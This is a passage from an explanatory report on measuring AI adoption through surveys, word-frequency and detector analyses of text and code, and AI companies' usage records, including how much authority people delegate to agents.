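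The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates how they interpreted the result. Many mentioned shame, or said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy. These answers make under-reporting more believable, but they don't show how many of the 30 points under-reporting explains. One respondent argued instead that only a small portion of students relied on AI for coursework, and that this led some others to assume most did.

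A list experiment can estimate how many people use AI without asking about their peers or requiring anyone to admit to using it. Researchers give a random half of the sample a list of, say, four harmless activities and ask only how many apply. The other half sees the same list with AI use added. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40 percent use AI. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this design to study cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates. According to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods, they sometimes confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive.

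In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that the bias depends on context. Where employers want their staff to use AI, people may exaggerate how much they use it, so it would be a mistake to add 30 points to workplace survey results based on the Chicago study.

### About two hours a week

Even without any shame or boasting, the rate depends heavily on the question. Three surveys of Americans from February and March 2026 show how much:

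- Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, found that 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.
- Gallup put the share of employees using AI in their role at half, but this included people who used it only occasionally over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.
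- The Census Bureau's household survey got 55 percent by asking about 11 work tasks, after describing AI broadly enough to include voice recognition.

The Real-Time Population Survey's 41 percent from the previous November falls within this range.

The Census survey also asked how often people used AI (U.S. Census Bureau, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). Of the 55 percent, 24 percent had used it every day in the previous week, 46 percent on some days and 30 percent not at all. So about 38 percent of all workers had used AI that week, and about 13 percent daily.

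The Bureau then asked people who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than one hour, 31 percent said one to two, 15 percent said three to four and 15 percent said more than four. Ten percent said AI had saved them no time, and 3 percent said it had lost them some.

These are weekly totals. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) wrote that AI cut the time workers needed for their assignments by one to two hours, which readers could easily take as a saving on each assignment. Taking the middle of each band and assuming six hours for the top one gives a rough average of two hours per user. Including the other 62 percent of workers lowers the average to about 45 minutes, or about 2 percent of a 40-hour week.

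Bick, Blandin and Deming report a very similar figure in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Using the Real-Time Population Survey, they estimate that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. The agreement suggests that the samples are sound, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are accurate, because both surveys ask almost the same question. They require people to imagine a week of work without AI, and someone who likes the software may overestimate how long the work would take without it.

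Neither figure shows who benefited from the saved time. An employee who finishes two hours early may get more work if her employer knows. If she hides her use of a chatbot, she can keep the two hours, and her employer will see the same output as before. This might partly explain why so few executives report any effect on productivity.

### Whether a weather app is AI

The best-known evidence that consumers use AI unknowingly comes from Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. They surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults in late 2024. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 36 percent said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50 percent said they had not and 14 percent were unsure. But when the researchers asked about six kinds of product that use AI, 99 percent said they had used at least one. Gallup concluded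 that nearly two thirds of Americans use AI without realising it.

The conclusion depends on which products were on the list. Over 80 percent of adults had used each of five products: weather forecasts, streaming, online shopping, social media and navigation. It is debatable whether using these products means using AI. Forecasters have long relied on physical simulations of the atmosphere, and a program can find the shortest route with fixed rules, although machine learning may improve both. Someone who opens a streaming service to play a particular album may ignore its recommendations.

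The sixth product, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, is AI by almost anyone's definition. Gallup published enough detail to redo the calculation for voice assistants alone.

| Said they had used AI | Share of adults | Share of this group who used an assistant | Assistant users as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 36% | 71% | 25.6% |
| No | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Not sure | 14% | 47% | 6.6% |
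| Total | 100% | | 49.7% |

On this stricter count, half of Americans used AI in the past week, rather than nearly all, and 24 percent did so without realising it, rather than 64 percent. The count misses some real use because chatbots were not among the six products. But 24 percent is still a lot of people, and the figure doesn't depend on treating weather apps as AI.

Gallup had reported a similar result before chatbots became popular. In autumn 2017, according to Security Magazine, it ran a postal survey of 3,297 adults with Northeastern University and found that about five in six Americans already used AI. The survey defined AI as any technology that can perform a task as humans do, which the report in the New Straits Times (2018) acknowledged might feel "overly broad". Use of navigation apps alone was 84 percent, enough to account for the whole result. The later rise to 99 percent is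 weak evidence that AI has spread, because the list of products had also changed.

### What people recognise

Researchers can also test whether people can identify AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports on a six-question test that 11,004 US adults took in December 2022. Each question offered four possible answers and "not sure". In the customer service question, the wrong answers included a detailed page of frequently asked questions and an online feedback survey (Pew, *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*).

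Thirty percent got all six right, and the average score was 3.7. People did best on fitness trackers (68 percent correct) and worst on email spam filters (51 percent). Some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If everyone who didn't know the spam filter answer had picked one of the four answers at random, a score of 51 percent would mean that only about 35 percent knew it. Many will have chosen "not sure" instead, so the real share is probably between 35 and 51 percent. Of people with a postgraduate degree, 53 percent got all six questions right, compared with 14 percent of those with no more than a high school diploma.

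People can pick the AI out of four options more easily than they can notice it unprompted while reading email. When the Melbourne survey asked whether particular technologies use AI, 47 percent of respondents did not know that social media uses it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in late 2022, the share was 44 percent then and 46 percent two years later. People had apparently learned little about the older systems during two years of publicity about ChatGPT.

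In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 29 percent thought first of chatbots when asked what technology AI brings to mind, and only 3 percent thought of search engines (Pew Research Center, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Thirty-six percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 27 percent in the 2022 survey. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 16 percent used chatbots that often, so at least 20 percent of adults must have had something else in mind. That may have included AI summaries in search results, which 60 percent said they read and another 10 percent were not sure whether they had read.

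Most of these questions are about products that people use themselves. A borrower can't see whether software scored her application, and knowing about spam filters wouldn't help her find out. Public awareness surveys therefore leave out the behind-the-scenes AI that affects individuals most.

### Adding AI to the time-use diary

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add questions about AI to its American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did over 24 hours. Interviews would start in January 2027 and run for two years. The bureau's notice invited comments on the proposal, and FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* reported that the questions still needed approval from the White House budget office.

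The Bureau wants to know whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, and how use differs between occupations and other groups. It also wants to relate AI use to the time people spend on work, education, leisure and "household production" (the notice's term, as quoted by the DC Sociological Society). This second aim could help most with measuring intensity. Researchers could see, for instance, whether people who use AI at work spend fewer hours working, instead of asking them to imagine a week without it. They would still have to account for other differences between users and non-users.

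The questions may help a little to uncover AI use that workers hide, because a worker has less to fear from a government interviewer than from her manager. They will not uncover use that people don't notice, unless the Bureau asks about specific products, as Gallup did. The order that required the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" may also apply to these questions by January, and it is hard to know how people will interpret that term in a question about their day.

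### Accepting what the software produces

Self-reports are good evidence that people knowingly use AI, fair evidence of how often, and much weaker evidence of how far they let it decide. The closest attempt to measure this last point is a survey of about 1,100 employed US adults that the polling firm Ipsos (2026) conducted in July for the research organisation Epoch AI. AI rarely did most or all of a task, but workers used 66 percent of its outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5 percent.

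A worker who leaves AI output unchanged may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. In the Melbourne survey, 42 percent said they at least sometimes relied on AI output without evaluating it. Sending a chatbot's email unedited delegates the choice of words, while approving a loan because the software recommended it may delegate the whole decision. A worker would report both the same way. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how often the worker overrules the software and what happens to her when she does.

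## Traces of AI in published text and software

Surveys capture only the AI use that people know about and will admit. Published text and software can also show undisclosed use, because language models tend to use certain words and coding patterns that often remain in the finished work. Only generative AI leaves these traces, so this method can't detect other automation such as fraud filters or credit scoring.

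### Estimating a share from word frequencies

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of scientists' reviews of papers submitted to conferences came from ChatGPT. Programs that judge one document at a time had proved unreliable, so the paper estimates the AI share of the whole collection without labelling any single review.

For comparison, the researchers took human-written reviews from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model write reviews using the papers and the reviewers' instructions. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each sample. Some adjectives are far more common in AI text. In reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference, a sentence was about 35 times more likely to contain "meticulous" after ChatGPT's release than before.

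An invented example with one word shows how to estimate the share of AI sentences in a new collection. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1 percent of human sentences, 4 percent of AI sentences, and 0.49 percent of sentences in the collection. If α is the share of AI sentences, then 0.49 = 4α + 0.1(1 − α), which gives α = 0.1, or 10 percent.

The full method uses all the adjectives. Let P(x) be the probability that a human sentence contains exactly the adjectives in sentence x, and Q(x) the same probability for an AI sentence. Each is the product of the probability of appearing, for every adjective in x, and the probability of not appearing, for every other adjective. If AI wrote a share α of the sentences in a collection, the probability of sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The researchers add up the logarithms of this probability for all the sentences and choose the α that makes the total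 largest. This method, called maximum likelihood, picks the share that makes the observed text most probable.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, then applied it to peer reviews from four AI conferences. They estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the Nature family of journals. The AI share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline.

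The weak point is the choice of comparison texts, because the AI sample depends on which model the researchers use and how they prompt it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two studies of this type estimated AI use in the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 35 and 18 percent.

The choice of human sample can also distort the estimates. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran the method on abstracts from 2021, before researchers had ChatGPT, so the correct estimate was about zero. With one set of word frequencies for all countries and fields, the average estimate was 4.4 percent. It was below 1 percent in mathematics and physics but 17 percent in economics and management, where writing already resembled a chatbot's more closely. Using separate word frequencies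 for each of 234 combinations of country and field left the average about the same but cut the standard deviation from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6. An estimate of 5 percent for a single field could therefore mean no AI use, but a rise from 5 to 20 percent within the same field is much harder to attribute to style.

### Press releases, complaints and job advertisements

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to four kinds of text outside science: about 687,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,000 company press releases, 304 million LinkedIn job advertisements and 16,000 press releases from United Nations country teams. The data begin in January 2022, which provides a baseline from before ChatGPT.

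| Text | Period | Estimated AI share of sentences | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% | about 16% |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | about 21% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.5% | about 13% |
| UN press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | about 11% |

The last column roughly corrects for the method's overestimates, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points on these texts in the study's own tests. For example, the method estimated an AI share of 17.1 percent for complaints when the true share was 15 percent. Even after the correction, the shares are large for a technology that had been publicly available for less than two years.

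In the job advertisements, for which the data end in October 2023, only 3 to 4 percent of the text across all firms appeared to come from AI. Among firms that advertised no more than two jobs a year, the share was 14.1 percent for those founded after 2015 and 4 percent for those founded before 1980. Business surveys show more AI use in large firms, but these firms repeat old advertisements and have staff to write new ones, as Liang and colleagues note. One type of document is therefore a poor guide to how much AI a firm uses overall.

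In all four kinds of text, the share began to rise a few months after ChatGPT's release, and growth slowed sharply or stopped in the second half of 2023. The researchers suggest that everyone who wanted to use AI for this writing may have already started, or that newer models may write more like people. In the second case, the measured share could stay flat while actual use grew.

### Counts since 2024

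A study of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak casts doubt on the idea that AI writing had levelled off for good. Their method needs no sample of AI text. They took 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT's release and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often people would have used each word without AI.

One of the words, "these", appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33 percent expected from the old trend. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help. If all of them contained "these", then 0.50 = β + 0.33(1 − β), so β = 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. Many AI-assisted abstracts won't contain the word, so the true share must be higher. Looking for any one of a large set of words solves most of this problem, because nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them.

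Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89 percent of papers from December 2025 had signs of AI assistance, up from 52 percent for all of 2024. For abstracts alone, the share rose from 31 to 68 percent over the same period.

The 89 percent measures presence, in the sense used earlier for firms, because a paper counts even if only one paragraph was polished with AI. In random 255-word passages, the share was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. It also varied by country, from 28 percent in the United Kingdom to 85 percent in South Korea for 2025 as a whole, which fits with scientists using AI to improve their English. The main uncertainty is whether people's own word choices have kept to the old trend. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up the words it uses most, which would inflate the estimate, or avoid them, which would lower it.

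Government documents contain less AI text, at least of the detectable kind:

- Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose maker partly funded the study. In early 2026 it flagged about 5 percent of the American text and 7 percent of the Chinese, up from almost nothing in 2021. The margins are wide (1 to 11 percent for the United States), and only four of the ten sources had a statistically significant signal.
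- *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a rate of 2.1 percent for British texts in 2026 and 6.5 percent for Swedish ones in 2025–26. Counting every motion with at least one flagged paragraph raises these to 15.5 and 9.4 percent, although some of the increase will be false alarms, which are more common with short texts.
- *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracks a single punctuation mark, the long dash without spaces that chatbots are known for. The share of congressional press releases with at least one rose from about 13 to 24.8 percent in 2025, after four stable years. Most offices with enough releases in both periods used it more than before. New staff after the 2024 election could explain part of the change.

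Atkinson and O'Bryan's method can provide evidence where official records do not. The Defense Department is exempt from the yearly inventory in which US agencies list their AI, but the detector flagged 10 percent of the text in Military Review, an Army journal. This is evidence of how the journal's contributors write essays, but only weak evidence of how the Army uses AI elsewhere.

### One newspaper article in eleven

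*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The researchers used Pangram to label each article as human, AI-generated or mixed. It labeled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and about 4 percent as mixed, for a total of 9.1 percent.

AI use was more common at smaller papers. The detector Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent at larger ones. Among topics, weather scored highest, while war and crime scored low. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 0.7 percent of news articles but about 4.5 percent of opinion pieces, many by guest writers such as politicians and executives.

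The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. If the detector is right about most of these articles, most of them used AI without telling readers.

A flag does not show how AI was used. A reporter may have asked a chatbot to tidy her prose, or to write the whole article from a few notes. The AI text may also have come from outside the newsroom. Russell and colleagues found an article that seemed human-written but included a quotation that AI had probably written before the reporter received it. Press releases contain so much AI text that a small newspaper that reprints them could publish a lot of it even if none of its journalists used a chatbot.

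The use of AI may have made articles less accurate. The researchers checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. But the AI-generated articles may have come from newspapers with fewer editors, which could explain some of the difference.

Pangram's accuracy needs independent support because employees of its maker are among the study's co-authors. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about 0.001 percent of human news articles, while outside researchers put the rate at 0.08 percent. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one, and it flagged five, or 0.1 percent. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a second commercial detector agreed with 78 percent of Pangram's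 AI labels and 98 percent of its human labels. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn in *The Measurement Revolution?*, AI models often make the same mistakes due to learning from similar data.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of error: it misses some AI text and flags some human text. The true-positive rate is the share of AI texts that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. If α is the true share of AI texts, then:

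flagged share = α × true-positive rate + (1 − α) × false-positive rate

Solving for α gives:

α = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the newspapers, the flagged share is 9.1 percent and a reasonable false-positive rate is 0.1 percent. The true-positive rate is less certain. If it is 90 percent, the corrected share is α = (0.091 − 0.001) / (0.90 − 0.001), or about 10 percent, slightly higher than the raw figure.

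The correction matters much more where AI use is rare. The table repeats the calculation for smaller flagged shares and for a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human articles.

| Articles | Flagged | Corrected share, 0.1% false positives | Corrected share, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
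| News in the three national papers | 0.7% | 0.7% | below zero |

Even a false-positive rate of 1 percent would cut the estimate for large papers by more than half. The estimate in the last row is negative because a detector with that error rate would flag 1 percent of articles even if nobody used AI. The 0.7 percent for the national papers is informative only if Pangram's false-positive rate is as low as the tests suggest.

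Individual accusations are riskier still. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, a detector with a 90 percent true-positive rate would catch 90 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 9,900 human-written articles, that would add 99, so more than half of the flagged articles would be human-written. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

### Software on GitHub

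Programmers publish a lot of code on GitHub, a website that records who changed which lines and when. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues used these records to estimate how much new code comes from AI, in a study published in Science.

The preprint *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a classifier trained to tell AI-written from human-written functions, the self-contained blocks that make up a program, in the language Python. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject. The preprint reports a score of 0.964 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that, given one AI function and one human function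 at random, the classifier would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI about 96 percent of the time.

That still leaves many errors, so Daniotti and colleagues applied the same correction as above. To use invented but plausible rates, a classifier that caught 90 percent of AI-written functions and wrongly flagged 10 percent of human-written ones would flag 33 percent of functions when the true share was 29 percent. It would also flag 10 percent of functions from 2018, when the true share was zero.

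*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, puts the share at 24 percent in France, 23 in Germany, 20 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China. The American share was about 5 percent in 2022. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code, and experienced ones for 27 percent.

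These figures describe the end of 2024, and the shares are probably much higher now. They also cover only one programming language and only public projects. China's figure is the least certain because many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a rival site. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the difficulty people in China and Russia had in accessing American models, and they expect Chinese models such as DeepSeek to narrow it.

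The preprint also notes that the US estimate, about 30 percent, is close to what Google and Microsoft claimed for their own code. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and outsiders cannot inspect the code or see how the companies count. A company could count every line a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool, including lines she later rewrites, or only the changes an AI agent completes by itself. The similar figures therefore only mildly support the GitHub estimate.

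### Automated web traffic

Web traffic from bots need not involve AI, though people sometimes cite its share of all traffic as proof that machines have taken over the internet. A bot is any program that requests web pages without a person clicking, and most kinds are much older than chatbots. Search engines use bots to index pages, shops use them to copy rivals' prices, and companies use them to check every few minutes that their own sites are working. A program that follows fixed rules can do all of this. Even a bot that gathers text to train an AI company's language model can be simple software.

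An AI agent that compares flights and fills in a booking form also sends requests, but it chooses each step based on what it finds on the page. A total for "bots" doesn't separate such agents from other programs. The usual way to tell programs apart is by the name that each request carries, but the operator can fake that name, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser may look like a person. Requests are also a poor unit of measurement, since one crawler can fetch a million pages while a family can plan a holiday with fifty.

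Measurements from companies that carry traffic for many websites are better than figures from security vendors, who sell protection against bots and benefit when the problem looks big. But request counts from either source don't measure how much people have handed over to AI.

### What a trace leaves out

Detection tends to miss AI text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound. This may be a modest problem for everyday writing, since workers in the Ipsos survey left about two thirds of AI output unchanged or nearly so. It is worse where writers have a reason to hide their use of AI. Outside researchers also can't examine private emails and memos, though employers can, and AI companies have logs of the chats used to write them.

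Detectors also become less accurate as AI models change. The GitHub study's AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which later models have long since surpassed. Suppose a detector caught 90 percent of AI code when its makers tested it but catches only 60 percent of what newer models write, and still wrongly flags 10 percent of human code. If AI now writes half of all code, the detector flags 35 percent. A researcher who corrects this figure with the old rates would estimate AI's share at (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 31 percent, and wrongly report that AI coding had barely grown since 2024.

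The standard remedy is to check a random sample of the texts under study and measure the error rates directly, because, as Dell and Rambachan explain, rates from another period or population may not carry over. This is unusually hard for AI authorship. A researcher can tell whether an article is about inflation by reading it, but she can't reliably tell whether AI wrote it. She would have to ask the author, and the method was meant to avoid relying on authors' honesty. Texts that predate AI writing tools give a clean measure of false positives, but nothing similar exists for the true-positive rate on current models, so the rise in AI use since 2022 is more certain than its level in 2026.

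Whether AI wrote a text is also very weak evidence of whether AI made the decision behind it. A person who asks a chatbot to write to the consumer bureau still decides whether to complain and about what. A detector would find no AI-written text in a loan letter that an underwriter typed herself, even if she had approved whatever the software recommended.

Code is a partial exception, because software acts once someone installs it. A function that sets a price or rejects an application keeps doing so whether a person or a model wrote it. People's control over such code depends on whether anyone reviewed it and could still change it, and GitHub's count of AI-written functions doesn't measure either.

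## What AI companies' usage and sales records show

AI companies keep logs of their customers' private chats and automated requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish summaries of these logs. Unlike surveys, the logs record what customers did rather than what they remember or admit. But each company's logs cover only its own products, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying data.

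### Sorting conversations by task

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. The edition *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) samples a million conversations from its chat site, Claude.ai, and a million records from the interface that customers' software uses, all from one week in February 2026. Claude itself matches each conversation to one of about 20,000 tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. The researchers work with totals for groups of conversations, and merge small groups to protect users' privacy.

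Empirical Economics of AI, an online research guide, points out that this method shows what people ask for but not what they do with the answer. A task also doesn't reveal the user's job. When Anthropic surveyed its users in spring 2026, 23 percent were managers, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions.

Programming is the most common use of Claude.ai. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of conversations in February, though these occupations have about 4 percent of US jobs. Of all conversations, 45 percent were for work, 42 percent were personal and 12 percent were for coursework. The personal share had risen seven points since November, partly because Super Bowl advertisements brought in new users, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the index.

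Anthropic also estimates that 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. This figure is cumulative across successive editions and does not account for how much of each task people still do without Claude, so it measures how widely Claude has been used rather than how heavily.

The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) samples conversations every day instead of during a single week, and sorts them by what they produce. Explanations were the most common output (17 percent), followed by documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent).

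OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), also relied on automated classifiers. It found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent of consumer use in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. OpenAI has since released country data for 2025, but *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data rank countries by ChatGPT messages per person without giving the rates. Anthropic publishes Claude use per working-age person, and Microsoft publishes the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Because the three companies measure different things, nobody can add their figures together to get a total.

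### Handing a task over or working together

Anthropic divides conversations into automation, where the user hands the task over, and augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. Automation includes "directive" requests, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. In augmentation, the user refines work together with Claude, asks for explanations, or has Claude check something the user has done.

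The split differs between chat and the application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and act on the reply. A company can use the API to sort emails or answer billing questions, and its customers may never learn that a model was involved.

| Sample | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not covered |
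| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | still dominant |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | sharply lower |

The chat figures up to November come from the *Economic primitives* edition, by Anthropic (2026), and the 77 percent comes from the September 2025 edition, the first to cover business use of the API. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first edition put augmentation at 57 percent and automation at 43 percent. In Anthropic's later figures, about 3 percent of chats fall into neither group.

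In chat, automation rose only three percentage points in just over a year, apart from a brief spike in August 2025. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude rather than hand tasks over to it.

The fall in API automation is harder to interpret. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. Another likely cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which now accounts for a large share of API traffic and splits each job into many small requests. For example, if 77 percent of other customers' requests still counted as automation, but Claude Code grew to half of all traffic and only 50 percent of its requests counted, the overall share would fall to 63.5 percent without any business automating less of its work.

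Two API workflows, sales outreach and trading, at least doubled their share between November and February. The sales work included researching potential customers and drafting unsolicited emails to them. In trading, Claude monitored markets, proposed investments and informed traders. The person who receives the email or takes the other side of the trade has no way to tell that AI was involved. The published trading category includes both informing traders and placing orders, and a model that places orders has much more authority than one that only informs a trader.

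Automation in Anthropic's sense is therefore a poor measure of delegated authority. A user who asks for a translation hands over the whole task, but the original text leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic separately has Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much each conversation leaves to its judgment. Translations and calculations score lowest, and apps, games and presentations score among the highest.

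People also delegate more to agents than to chatbots, even for the same kind of output. On this scale, Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points above conversations in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more within the same kind of task, and the rest because the mix of outputs differs. A blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, and a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's stronger models more often, but the gap is still 0.26 points when both groups use Sonnet.

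### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time Claude works before it stops or hands back to the user) lasted about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI research. Only the longest turns grew much, with the 99.9th percentile (exceeded by one turn in a thousand) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, according to MarketNews' repost of the study's charts (2026).

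These times are much shorter than the hours often quoted for what AI can do. The research organisation METR had estimated that a recent Claude model could complete tasks of about five hours. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost, explains that this is how long the tasks would take a person. An agent might finish one in minutes.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user switched this off. New users let it run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Both rates can rise together because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so interrupting matters more once they no longer do. Experienced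 users had apparently moved from checking everything in advance to watching and intervening, although the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely they watched.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Software therefore now approves most of Claude Code's actions on these plans. The February figures no longer describe these plans, and a future rise in automatic approval would be weak evidence of users' trust, because many people never change a default.

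For agents that customers built on the API, Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, an AI vendor's summary of the same study, gives three figures:

- 80 percent of actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.
- 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

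These shares count all actions equally. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where an agent may open dozens of files before it changes one line, so harmless steps make up most of the total. At the average rate, an agent system that takes a million actions a day would still take 8,000 irreversible ones. Reversible actions may also never be reversed. For example, a company can correct a wrongly refused refund only if somebody notices the mistake.

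Another way to measure authority is to ask who chooses the goal and who chooses the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made 80 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it), according to Bishop (2026), in *Anthropic Research Shows Claude AI Boosts Non-Coders' Productivity*. The two kinds of decision overlap, though, because choosing a method can settle a question the user never thought to ask, such as which customers' records a program discards as errors.

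### The company that uses Claude most

Anthropic is an extreme case of AI use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

The ratio probably exaggerates how much the agents do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include the waiting, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. But an active agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, so hours can also understate its work. Employees responded by spending more time setting up and supervising agents, which rose from 10 percent of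 interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" corresponds to level AL4 on Anthropic's scale, at which Claude leads the work instead of an employee, but people still supervise it.

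Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model may misjudge whether it or the researcher supplied the decisive idea, and if a newer model did the later ratings, some of the rise could come from the change in rater. An increase from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss as rating noise, but nobody could rely on the 26 percent figure until an outside panel had rated a sample of the same projects. Even an accurate figure would describe only one AI company, whose staff have unlimited access to its product and know how to use it. A month earlier, Anthropic's head of economics wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) that there was "not one job for which all associated tasks are systematically handled by AI".

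### Outside checks

Researchers outside the AI companies can't rerun these studies on the original chats, so Somerstep, Guha and colleagues built a similar index from public data in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. After they removed duplicates and non-English chats, about 1.67 million remained, and a language model judged 47 percent of them relevant to work. The model summarised each work-related chat as a single request, a search program found the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning, and a second model discarded poor matches.

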